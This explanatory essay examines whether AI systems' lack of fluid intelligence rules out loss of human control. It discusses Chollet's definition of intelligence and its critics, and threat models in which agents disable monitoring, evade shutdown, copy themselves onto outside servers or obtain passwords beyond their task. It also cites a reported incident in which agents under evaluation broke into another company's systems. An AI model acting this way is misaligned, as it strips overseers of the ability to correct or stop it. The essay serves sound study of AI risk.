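# Does a lack of fluid intelligence make AI systems safe from loss of control?

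## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Loss of control, in the debate over AI risk, is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only by making very great sacrifices, or not at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. Some skeptics hold that AI systems cannot cause loss of control because they lack fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems for which neither past experience nor built-in knowledge supplies a ready method. The best known of these skeptics is François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs puzzle tests meant to measure that ability in machines. Their position is a form of capability skepticism, the view that AI is safe because it is not capable enough. Goal skeptics instead think AI is safe because they expect even a very capable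 AI to have no goals of its own that conflict with ours.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the term fluid intelligence in 1943, in a paper on testing adult intelligence. He complained that existing tests measured schooling and vocabulary as much as intelligence, and proposed that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his definitions. Fluid ability is a general capacity to tell things apart and to "perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", where fundaments are the things a person compares. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability originally formed these habits, but they no longer require fresh insight. JoVE's teaching page *Cattell's Theory of Intelligence* gives the examples of figuring out how to operate a new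 gadget, which relies heavily on fluid intelligence, and naming a country's capital, which draws on crystallized intelligence.

Cattell got much of the idea from Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One man who had lost his right temporal lobe scored far above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal ones such as mazes and block patterns. Hebb remarked that if nobody had given the man the other tests, his conversation and standard IQ result might have seemed convincing evidence that his mind was unimpaired. Hebb also observed that a person may need intellectual power to first find a better response, but not necessarily to keep producing it.

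The same problem can often be solved with either ability. John Horn, who developed the theory with Cattell, imagined a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who knows algebra calls the number of one-legged patients *x*. They wear *x* shoes, and half of the other 100 − *x* patients wear two each, which makes another 100 − *x*, so the total is 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra may notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, just like the one-legged ones, and reach the same answer. You can't tell from the answer alone which method the solver used, and Cattell thought that intelligence tests measure a combination of the two abilities at every age.

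The difficulty is greater with machines. Skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task regardless of how it learned to, is easy to observe. But *ARC-AGI Series*, an account of Chollet's tests by ARC Prize, the organization that runs them, warns that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, which is why Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In Cattell's theory, a person's settled habits come from their own earlier insight, whereas an AI system can pick up similar habits from text that records other people's thinking.

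### Agents and loss of control

The debate is mainly about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting through software or machines. An agent repairing a faulty program might read the code, run it, change it and test the result without anyone approving each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly richer definition, in which an agent can "adaptively perform complex tasks". The plainer definition is safer here because skeptics dispute how far these systems adapt at all.

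The same report, which synthesizes the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the closest thing to a consensus source on loss of control. By its definition, people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and reining it in again would be "extremely costly" or cannot be done at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between these two cases, "extremely costly" and "impossible". Responders can still act in the first case, but in the second the loss of control is permanent. Even a permanent loss of control need not involve human extinction.

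Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, uses a similar definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Neither definition mentions how hard it would be to regain control. If an agent escaped its restrictions for a few weeks and engineers then shut it down without much trouble, that could count as loss of control under the UN panel's definition but would not under Bengio and colleagues'. This report uses the stricter definition from here on.

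Bengio and colleagues also separate active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling monitoring or evading attempts to shut them down. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control because they come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose their own authority. Their report mainly discusses the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in a single definition. The skeptical claim seems most natural when applied to the active kind, where a system has to get past people who are trying to restrain it, but without a qualification it covers both.

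Deliberate misuse differs from loss of control. If a criminal sends an agent to break into a bank and can call it off at any moment, the agent is under the criminal's control. Bengio and colleagues accordingly treat malicious use, the intentional use of a system to cause harm, as a separate category of risk from malfunctions, which include loss of control. But someone might also cause loss of control deliberately, by instructing an agent to undermine human control, whether out of malice or from a belief that AI should be freer. The Singapore document lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents as a further route. Under the definition, loss of control depends on whether anyone can still rein the system in, whatever the motive of the person who started it. A skeptic can therefore regard misuse as a grave danger and still hold the claim about fluid intelligence, since a human user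 can supply whatever adaptability the tool lacks.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires three factors: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The argument from fluid intelligence concerns only capabilities. The table of relevant capabilities in Bengio and colleagues' report includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication, but it does not list fluid intelligence by name. The closest entries are the capacity to achieve goals "in spite of obstacles" and the pairing of autonomous replication with adaptation. Bengio and colleagues add that experts do not agree on which combination or level of these capabilities would be enough.

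### The argument in two premises

Laid out in steps, the skeptical argument is short:

1. These AI systems lack fluid intelligence.
2. Causing a loss of control requires fluid intelligence.
3. Therefore, these AI systems cannot cause a loss of control.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. A householder reasons the same way in thinking, "The local burglar can't pick locks, and nobody gets into this house without picking a lock, so the house is safe." The first premise would stop being true if the burglar learned to pick locks, and the second would be false if a back window were open.

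The premise that current AI systems lack fluid intelligence describes particular systems at a particular date. Researchers can test it, but it could become false with the next model or with a better harness, the software around a model that stores its notes, passes it information and carries out its actions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They added that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Findings about earlier systems therefore cannot settle whether the premise holds for the systems of late 2026.

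Like the remark about the house, the premise that loss of control requires fluid intelligence is a claim about the world. Whether it is true depends on computer networks, the people who guard them, and how much of what an escaping agent would meet is new to it, so no test score can establish it. Checking it requires going through the ways control could be lost and asking what each step demands. The answer may also change as the world changes. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. A company that gives an agent more access and permissions may be removing obstacles that the agent would otherwise have had to find its own way around.

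Either premise can be false while the other is true. AI systems might gain the fluid intelligence that loss of control requires, or they might continue to lack it when loss of control does not require it. In either case, the argument no longer shows that the systems are safe, but this does not prove that they are dangerous. They might still have no propensity to undermine control, or no opportunity to do so.

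Fluid intelligence also comes in degrees, as does novelty, the part of a situation that a system's training and built-in knowledge did not prepare it for. Let *f* be a system's fluid intelligence, and *f*\* the least amount with which any system could cause a loss of control in the world as it is now. (A single scale is a simplification.) The conclusion follows if *f* < *f*\*. Showing that a system adapts less well than a person establishes only that *f* is below the human level. That is enough if *f*\* is at or above the human level, but if *f*\* is lower, the skeptic still has to show that *f* is below it.

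### How much the conclusion rules out

People draw three conclusions from a lack of fluid intelligence, and these differ considerably in how much safety they imply. "Cannot cause a loss of control" is the middle one.

| Conclusion | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| No serious autonomous harm | An agent disrupts a hospital's network without anyone having told it to, even if staff stop it within the hour |
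| No lasting escape from control | An agent keeps copies of itself running on outside servers, and people can clear them out only at enormous cost or not at all |
| No takeover against human resistance | AI systems hold power that governments have tried to take back and cannot |

A successful takeover would include a lasting escape, and a lasting escape would itself be a serious harm because it would be extremely hard to reverse. Showing that there will be no serious autonomous harm therefore also shows that there will be no lasting escape or takeover. The reverse does not hold. Someone could be quite sure that no present system could defeat a determined human effort to stop it and still expect plenty of damage. In the notation above, each outcome has its own threshold, and the threshold for serious harm can be no higher than the one for lasting escape, which can be no higher than the one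 for takeover. How far apart they are is an empirical question. The hospital incident would not disprove the claim that there will be no lasting escape, and an argument that takeover requires great ingenuity gives little reason to think such an incident won't happen.

The conclusion also needs a date, because "not yet" is a claim about existing systems, and one that many people who worry about AI have accepted. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That summer, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in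 a real system. The panel's brief on the episode, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

Some experts make a much stronger claim than "not yet", arguing that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities. To support this, a skeptic needs a reason why no future system will have enough fluid intelligence, and today's test results cannot provide one. An intermediate position is that systems built by present methods will never have enough, but systems built on some other principle might. Someone who holds this view has a reason to watch for new methods, while someone who says "not yet" has to watch every new model.

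The main opponents of this claim are threat-modelers, researchers who work out step by step how a harm could happen and what abilities each step requires. They argue that a dangerous agent needs only persistence and skill in familiar domains, such as programming and hacking. A persistent agent keeps pursuing its goal despite failures, by retrying, running for a long time or running many copies. If they are right, an agent could escape human control without ever facing a problem that requires much fluid intelligence.

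## How does Chollet tell intelligence from skill?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet sought to define intelligence in a way that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. Until then, researchers had mostly tested how well a system did one thing, such as playing a game or labeling photographs. Chollet thought they were measuring the wrong thing, because skill is a product of intelligence. Just as someone can own a chair without knowing any carpentry, a machine can have a skill without the intelligence that first produced it.

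### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that high skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine, because a machine's skill may reflect the intelligence of its developers. Nobody is born knowing chess, and even a strong player has had time for only a limited number of games, so the player must have used general abilities to learn from them. For decades, many AI researchers expected that a machine would also need something like general intelligence to play chess well. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its engineers had supplied rules for evaluating positions and built hardware that could examine about 200 million positions per second.

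A developer can give a system skill through built-in knowledge, as IBM did, or through training data. In the extreme case, a system could store the right response to every situation that a task can produce, and perform perfectly without working anything out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the newest of Chollet's tests, describes a more practical method for tasks whose answers a computer can check. The developer asks a model to invent and solve new tasks of the same type, checks the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats the process. This can produce millions of tasks. Eventually almost any task on the test resembles one from training, and the model has little left to adapt to.

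### Degrees of generalization

Chollet wanted to measure generalization, the ability to handle new situations. He distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a staircase for the first time, but its programmer has already written a routine for climbing stairs. If the robot climbs the staircase, that doesn't show it can handle situations its programmer didn't anticipate. Chollet gives full credit only for handling what neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Similarly, he considers a situation new to a person if neither evolution nor past experience prepared them for it.

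He then sorts systems by how far they can generalize:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations that its programmer has covered completely | A tic-tac-toe program that has the best move stored for every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples | An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in photos it has never seen |
| Broad | A wide range of related tasks, including situations that nobody foresaw | A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
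| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A person who learns to fly a helicopter |

The developer can list in advance how the cat and dog photos vary, such as in lighting, breed and pose, but nobody can make such a list for every kitchen. The coffee might be in a cookie tin, or the kettle might be broken, and the robot would have to work out what to do. Chollet wrote that machine learning had mostly dealt with local generalization. The only certain example of extreme generalization he could give was human beings, possibly along with some other animals.

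These degrees describe how far a system can generalize, but not how much help it needed to do so. One robot might need to practice in three kitchens before it can work in unfamiliar ones, while another might need three million. Chollet's definition accounts for this difference.

### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His measure of efficiency accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled at tasks the practice did not cover. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

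In the formal version, a system goes through a course of training (a "curriculum") and produces a "skill program", which then performs the task by itself. Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that produces the programs and skill to the programs themselves.

To compare knowledge with experience, Chollet needs a common unit, and he uses the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For each task, he considers the shortest program that performs well enough, called the solution here, and asks how much of it the system already had, how much the training supplied, and how much the system had to find for itself. With most of its subscripts removed, the formula is:

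*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ ( *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ) ]

The sum Σ runs over all the curricula that would bring the system to the required level of skill, and *p* is the probability of each curriculum. The other terms are as follows:

- The **scope** is the set of tasks over which the average runs. A system has no intelligence score in general, only a score over some scope.
- **Task value** is *ω* × *θ*. The level of skill required is *θ*, and *ω* is a weight that the person doing the measuring chooses. The weight puts different tasks on a common scale and can make some count for more than others.
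- **Priors**, *P*, are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. A system that starts with nothing relevant has *P* = 0, and one whose developer has written in the whole solution has *P* = 1.
- **Experience**, *E*, is the relevant information that the system receives during training, as a multiple of the solution's length. Information counts only if the system has not already absorbed it.
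- **Generalization difficulty**, *GD*, is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting knowledge and the best possible solution to the training tasks. If that training solution is already enough to pass the test, *GD* is 0. If the training solution and the starting knowledge are no help at all, *GD* is 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems reach a skill level of 0.9 on the same task, one after 10 rounds of practice and the other after 10,000. The slow system repeats the same ten exercises a thousand times. The task has a weight of 1, both systems start with a tenth of the solution, and each round offers another hundredth. The generalization difficulty is 0.8 for both, because the starting knowledge and the ten exercises together leave four fifths of the solution to be found. To keep the calculation simple, assume each system has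 only one possible curriculum.

The fast system's experience is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3.6. The slow system's experience is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.1 + 100), or about 0.007. The fast system scores about 500 times higher, even though the two have equal test results.

The repeated exercises count against the slow system because it fails to absorb the information in them. Each time it misses a piece of information, the next round supplies it again, and Chollet adds it to *E* again. If the system had already learned everything in the exercises, further rounds would add nothing to *E*.

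Differences this large occur in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000. But the survey compared cost with performance, while Chollet's formula counts information and excludes computing costs.

### Why nobody can compute it

Outside of invented examples, nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find the shortest program that outputs something, you would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify these in advance. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich explains in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that no computable method can even estimate algorithmic complexity to within a fixed margin of error. If one could, subtracting the margin from its estimate would give a computable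 lower bound on complexity that rises without limit, which a known theorem rules out.

Chollet's measure also depends on the choice of programming language. A program may be short in one language and long in another. Theorists usually ignore this because the difference is at most a constant, but Chollet's formula contains ratios, which a constant can change greatly. In Gurevich's example, the missing part of a solution has length 1 and the whole solution has length 100, so the generalization difficulty is 1/100, close to the easiest possible. In a language that adds a million to both lengths, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, close to the hardest possible.

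Gurevich still finds the idea useful and thinks it doesn't really depend on the formalism, which serves more as inspiration. In practice, researchers use substitutes for the formalism. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a player faces an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's report on the previous year's contest, equates this "action efficiency" with learning efficiency. The two are not quite the same, because internal reasoning does not count as a move. A system that thinks for hours before each move can therefore match the score of one that sees the answer at once.

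### High skill with almost no intelligence

Under Chollet's definition, a stone and a perfect chess computer can both have an intelligence of zero. No amount of training gives the stone the required skill, so the formula has no curriculum to sum over. The chess computer has the skill, but if its developer built in the whole solution, it has nothing left to work out, so *GD* and the score are both 0. The score is also 0 if training covered the task so densely that the test contains nothing new.

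If the developer gives a system expert skill in programming, accounting, persuasion and a thousand other domains in the same way, each domain contributes zero to its intelligence score, so the average is still zero. A system can therefore have very low fluid intelligence, the *f* in the skeptical argument, and still have any level of skill in any number of domains, as long as it works on familiar tasks.

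A system with a low score is slower to become good at tasks nobody prepared it for. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argued that large language models like GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty, because novel situations by definition offer few examples to learn from. A low score is therefore reassuring only about routes to loss of control that depend on the system handling such situations.

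Developers can also make more tasks familiar to a system by training it on them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate tasks in any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and a computer can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, and companies have spent heavily on training environments for it. *ARC-AGI-3* also attributes some fluid intelligence to these models, so a system with none is an idealization. But much of their skill can still come from training that covered similar tasks.

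The definition also gives little credit for trial and error. In ARC-AGI-3, a player that blindly tries hundreds of moves scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules, even if both finish the game. That makes sense in a test of intelligence, but trial and error can still succeed outside a test. For example, an agent could break into a system by guessing ten thousand passwords, unless the system locks it out or someone notices the failed attempts.

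### Objections to the definition

Chollet measures human-like intelligence, over roughly the range of tasks that people can learn. Critics have objected to using people as the standard, but Chollet argues that no mind is general in an absolute sense, because every mind suits some problems better than others. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example that people are good at finding the shortest path that meets some conditions but terrible at finding the longest. Chollet also wants machines and people to start a test with the same priors, which psychologists call core knowledge. Infants are born with this knowledge or acquire it very early. It covers the existence of objects, the fact that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

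The same *Notes* express uncertainty about whether an AI system needs priors like ours, and doubt that the human mind works with anything like "priors". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that the human yardstick makes the definition anthropocentric. Chollet argues that without common priors, a test would partly measure what the developers had put in, and that people are the one clear example of the ability he wants to measure. Rival approaches also use people as a reference point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind framework, compares AI with human abilities and criticizes existing benchmarks for covering too little of human cognition.

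This is a good defense of the definition as a way to compare AI with people, but loss of control involves different tasks. An agent trying to keep itself running would have to deal with servers, passwords and security software. It might adapt quickly to surprises there and slowly to colored puzzles, or the other way around, and we can't tell which from its score on tasks that people find natural.

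Other critics think that intelligence depends on what a system can do, however it learned to do it. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) imagines a language model that reliably gives correct answers in some domain but is then frozen so that it can never learn again. Ng still calls the model intelligent in that domain, and would say the same of a system that relied on memorized answers, provided that they were right. Several definitions of AGI also emphasize results. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework is based on performance and capabilities rather than the processes behind them.

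Chollet could reply that present performance is a poor guide to how a system will do when the tasks change. Ng largely agrees, and treats the ability to move from one set of tasks to another as a second dimension of intelligence, the one that Chollet's measure captures. So they disagree mostly about which dimension should be called intelligence. Both matter for safety, since the frozen model could do as much harm in its domain after the freeze as before.

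Chen offers several counterexamples to the idea that intelligence is learning efficiency. In one, AI systems quickly memorize hundreds of thousands of data points, which would seem to make them far more intelligent than people. Chollet's formula avoids this result because a task that requires only memorization has no generalization difficulty and adds nothing to the score. In another, a student learns quickly at first but slows down near mastery, while a classmate starts slowly and is faster at the end. Chollet can say which student is more intelligent once the required skill level *θ* is fixed, but whoever sets the test chooses *θ*, and a different choice may reverse the order.

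Chen's remaining counterexample is harder to answer. Studies suggest that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. Psychologists do find that fluid intelligence falls from early adulthood onward, but few people would accept that a four-year-old is more intelligent than her parents. Chollet might say that children are better only at certain kinds of learning, such as picking up a language, and would not learn better than adults across a wider scope of tasks.

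Chollet's definition descends from an earlier one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bennett objects that both definitions assign intelligence to software, when success also depends on the hardware and on the environment, including the people who decide what counts as success. The same program may succeed with one body and fail with another, so a claim about the program alone is pointless. A defender of these definitions can count the hardware and the harness as part of the system, but then a measurement applies only to that combination.

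When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wondered what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He doubts that any model can match the broad everyday notion of intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's approach with the Levels of AGI framework and *A Definition of AGI* and concludes that the three measure different quantities. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim that AI systems had already reached AGI, because they outperformed educated adults on many cognitive tasks, only if AGI was defined by performance. A skeptic and a threat modeler could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

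## Why does Chollet reject AI catastrophe?

Chollet has argued against the more dramatic predictions about AI since at least 2012, when he published the essay "The Singularity Is Not Coming". His better-known reason for thinking AI systems are safe is that they are not intelligent enough. He also thinks that even a highly intelligent machine would be harmless unless someone gave it goals of its own and the freedom to pursue them.

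### The essay on an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better successor, which builds a better one still, and machines soon become far more intelligent than humans. In November 2017 Chollet argued against this idea in an essay that his website lists as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", though early readers knew it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Within days Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had named the machine that starts the process a "seed AI", answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.

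Chollet mainly argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger situation that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus would learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language with a few thousand words and never learned to read. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

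Chollet supported this by pointing out that most people with very high IQs lead ordinary lives. *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018), a largely sympathetic commentary in Mind Matters, repeats his examples of Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, with 124. Many mediocre scientists have IQs just as high.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly alike compared with the range of possible minds, so we can learn little about a very different mind from differences among people. Humans walked on the Moon, for example, even though the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games. Although no person could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone, the program far surpassed the best human players in three days.

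Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because the real world has patterns. His example was Laplace's rule for predicting flips of a possibly biased coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next flip as (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. But with a biased coin, its predictions approach the true bias, whichever side the coin favors. One method can therefore be far more general than another in the real world, even if neither works in every conceivable world.

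### Friction

The rest of the essay dealt with self-improvement. In the simplest model of an explosion, a system's ability *X* grows by the same factor in each round:

*X*(*t* + 1) = *X*(*t*) × *a*, where *a* > 1

If *a* is 1.1, ability grows about 2.6-fold in 10 rounds and nearly 14,000-fold in 100. Chollet denied that any complex real-world system grows this way. Empires use their armies to gain the means for larger ones, and investors reinvest their profits, but neither grows without limit. He expected the same of AI because improving one part of a system turns other parts into bottlenecks, smarter parts are harder to coordinate, and rapid growth provokes opposition. He thought science was the best comparison, and judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half century before, even though society was spending far more on research. He wrote that self-improving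 systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement", meaning that they either progress steadily or rise for a while and then level off.

Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracies, which a single AI system would not have. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) liked parts of Chollet's essay but thought science had been accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to build tools that help them discover more.

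Economic growth is a good counterexample to Chollet's general claim, since the economy is about as complex as systems get, but it doesn't show that AI research will grow the same way. Chollet could be wrong that exponential growth is impossible and still be right that AI will run into enough friction to prevent an explosion.

### Risks that need no explosion

Even if he is right, an AI system could still become capable enough to cause a loss of control, because steady progress eventually passes any fixed threshold. Suppose that, on an invented scale, a system's fluid intelligence is 40 today and loss of control requires 100. The system would reach 100 in 12 years if its score rose by 5 points a year, and in about five years if it grew by 20 percent a year. The slower growth would give people about seven more years to prepare, which matters a great deal.

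Chollet's other possibility, that progress levels off, would prevent this only if it leveled off below *f*\*. He gave no reason to expect that. In fact, he allowed that civilization as a whole might eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any single person's, but he denied that one machine could do it alone and quickly.

Barak makes a similar distinction. He finds it unhelpful to think of computer systems as a new species, and doubts that a high IQ by itself gives anyone much power. But he writes "I am with the alarmists" on whether we should worry about deploying technology that we can't fully predict and that could have very bad consequences.

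The 2017 essay's point about opposition does apply to an agent that never improves itself. If an agent escaped and began copying itself, companies would close its accounts and fix the weaknesses it had used. This opposition gives some reason to expect that an escape would not last, but the strength of that reason depends on whether anyone notices the agent in time.

But in the same essay, Chollet argued that human intelligence is mostly external, stored in books, computers and institutions, and summed this up as "We are our tools". An AI agent can use many of the same tools. If its user has given it the necessary access, it can download software that experts wrote, look up how other people solved a problem, and rent computers. If ability depends as much on tools as Chollet thought, even an unintelligent agent with access to them may be able to do a lot.

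### Manipulation by simple algorithms

In his March 2018 essay "What Worries Me About AI", Chollet did take seriously the danger of mass manipulation by fairly simple algorithms that choose what people read. According to the summary on his website, the essay advises developers not to use AI to manipulate their users, but to give it to them as a tool for gaining more control over their own circumstances.

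It takes very little intelligence to manipulate people in this way. Suppose a social network shows each of two versions of a political story to 10,000 users. It keeps the version that draws more angry comments and tests it against a new one the next day. After a year the network may be very good at making people angry, although its software has no understanding of anger or politics. This only requires a large audience, a way to measure how people react, and many attempts.

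This is not yet a loss of control in the strict sense, because the company can change or switch off its algorithm, but it could contribute to passive loss of control. Still, by 2018 Chollet believed that an algorithm with almost no fluid intelligence could harm a whole society if the people running it used it badly.

### The Mindscape interview

Chollet gave his fullest answer on AI takeover in June 2024, on the Mindscape podcast. The host, physicist Sean Carroll, guessed that Chollet did not think a takeover very likely. Chollet agreed and gave two independent arguments.

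One reason Chollet gives is that nothing in existence leads to AGI. He told Carroll that researchers were "on an off ramp" and needed new ideas. He described large language models as curves fitted to their training data, able to fill in the gaps between examples they had seen but not to invent anything. He also thought it rather pointless to plan for the risks of something so unknown, and expected people to make real progress on handling AGI once they began to have it.

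This argument is a version of "not yet", so it needs updating as the technology changes. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot invent anything. The advice to wait is also risky, because if AGI arrived as a product, people would be learning to handle it while millions were already using it.

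The other argument would still apply even if someone built AGI. Intelligence as Chollet defines it is "just a pathfinding ability", he told Carroll, and a system can be excellent at finding paths without having any goals. A car's navigation system, for instance, can plan a route to any address but has no destination of its own.

To create something like SkyNet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, a developer would have to add several things to intelligence:

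- the ability to perceive the world and act in it without going through people
- values of its own
- the ability to set its own goals without human supervision

Chollet thought that adding all this to a very capable machine was obviously a bad idea, and that anyone who did so would be engineering the danger "very deliberately". Without these additions, he considered AGI no more dangerous than other powerful tools. He compared it to nuclear energy, which people can use to generate clean power or to make a bomb.

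But after going through the list, and imagining that the developer adds superintelligence last, he remarked that "this whole thing already starts being dangerous even before you add intelligence". In other words, goals and autonomy create the danger, and intelligence makes it worse. His position in the interview comes to this:

| | No goals or autonomy of its own | Its own goals and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
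| **Low intelligence** | Harmless, apart from misuse | Already dangerous |
| **High intelligence** | A tool, dangerous only in human hands | The most dangerous, like SkyNet |

Chollet said that the systems in the top right cell are unsafe despite their low intelligence, so he didn't treat low intelligence as a safeguard in itself. He relied instead on nobody building the systems in the right-hand column.

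He did not say how dangerous such a system would be. He may have been thinking of an armed drone that chooses its own targets badly, which could kill many people without permanently escaping its owners' control. His remark contradicts the claim that unintelligent systems can do no serious harm on their own. He could still consistently hold that a lasting escape or a takeover would require intelligence, though he didn't argue for that in the interview.

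Elsewhere in the conversation, he gave reasons to be wary of unintelligent systems in particular. When a language model makes a mistake, he said, its developers can correct that one answer but can rarely correct the whole category of mistakes it belongs to. They could explain the mistake to a truly intelligent system, and it would apply the lesson everywhere. He advised listeners not to delegate any decisions to a language model, not even the writing of their emails.

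### Does anyone have to engineer the danger?

Chollet asked Carroll why anyone would want to give autonomous goals to a potentially very capable machine. Several listeners answered in the comments that people would do it anyway, and one expected them to do it to get better weapons. There is also a commercial reason to do it, since an assistant that needs permission for every click saves its user very little work.

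By September 2026, anyone could buy much of what was on Chollet's list. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as a leader in using computers and browsing the web. *GPT‑6 Astra*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reports that the company planned to offer the model within days to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and to developers for use in their own products. A customer who connects such a model to a suitable harness can let it work through a long task without approving each step.

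The developers deliberately made their models good at acting on their own, but they did so to make a useful product. Similarly, car makers intended their cars to go fast, but did not intend them to kill pedestrians. Chollet's argument is reassuring only if building a dangerous system requires a developer to intend the danger, or at least to recognize that the design is reckless. It is much less reassuring if the dangerous features are also the ones that customers pay for.

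Chollet's own organization, ARC Prize, now counts some goal-setting as part of intelligence, though in 2024 he described it as something a developer would have to add. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting as one of the four components of agentic intelligence that the test measures, since players have to work out their goals for themselves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

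Chollet could fairly answer that working out the aim of a game is different from having values. If a user tells an agent to keep a website running, the agent might decide that it needs the administrator's password. The agent has then chosen an intermediate goal, but the final goal still came from the user. On this view, agents still lack values of their own, and it would take a further argument to show that training could unintentionally give them values. But the missing values may not matter much, because an agent can do something its user never wanted while pursuing a goal the user chose.

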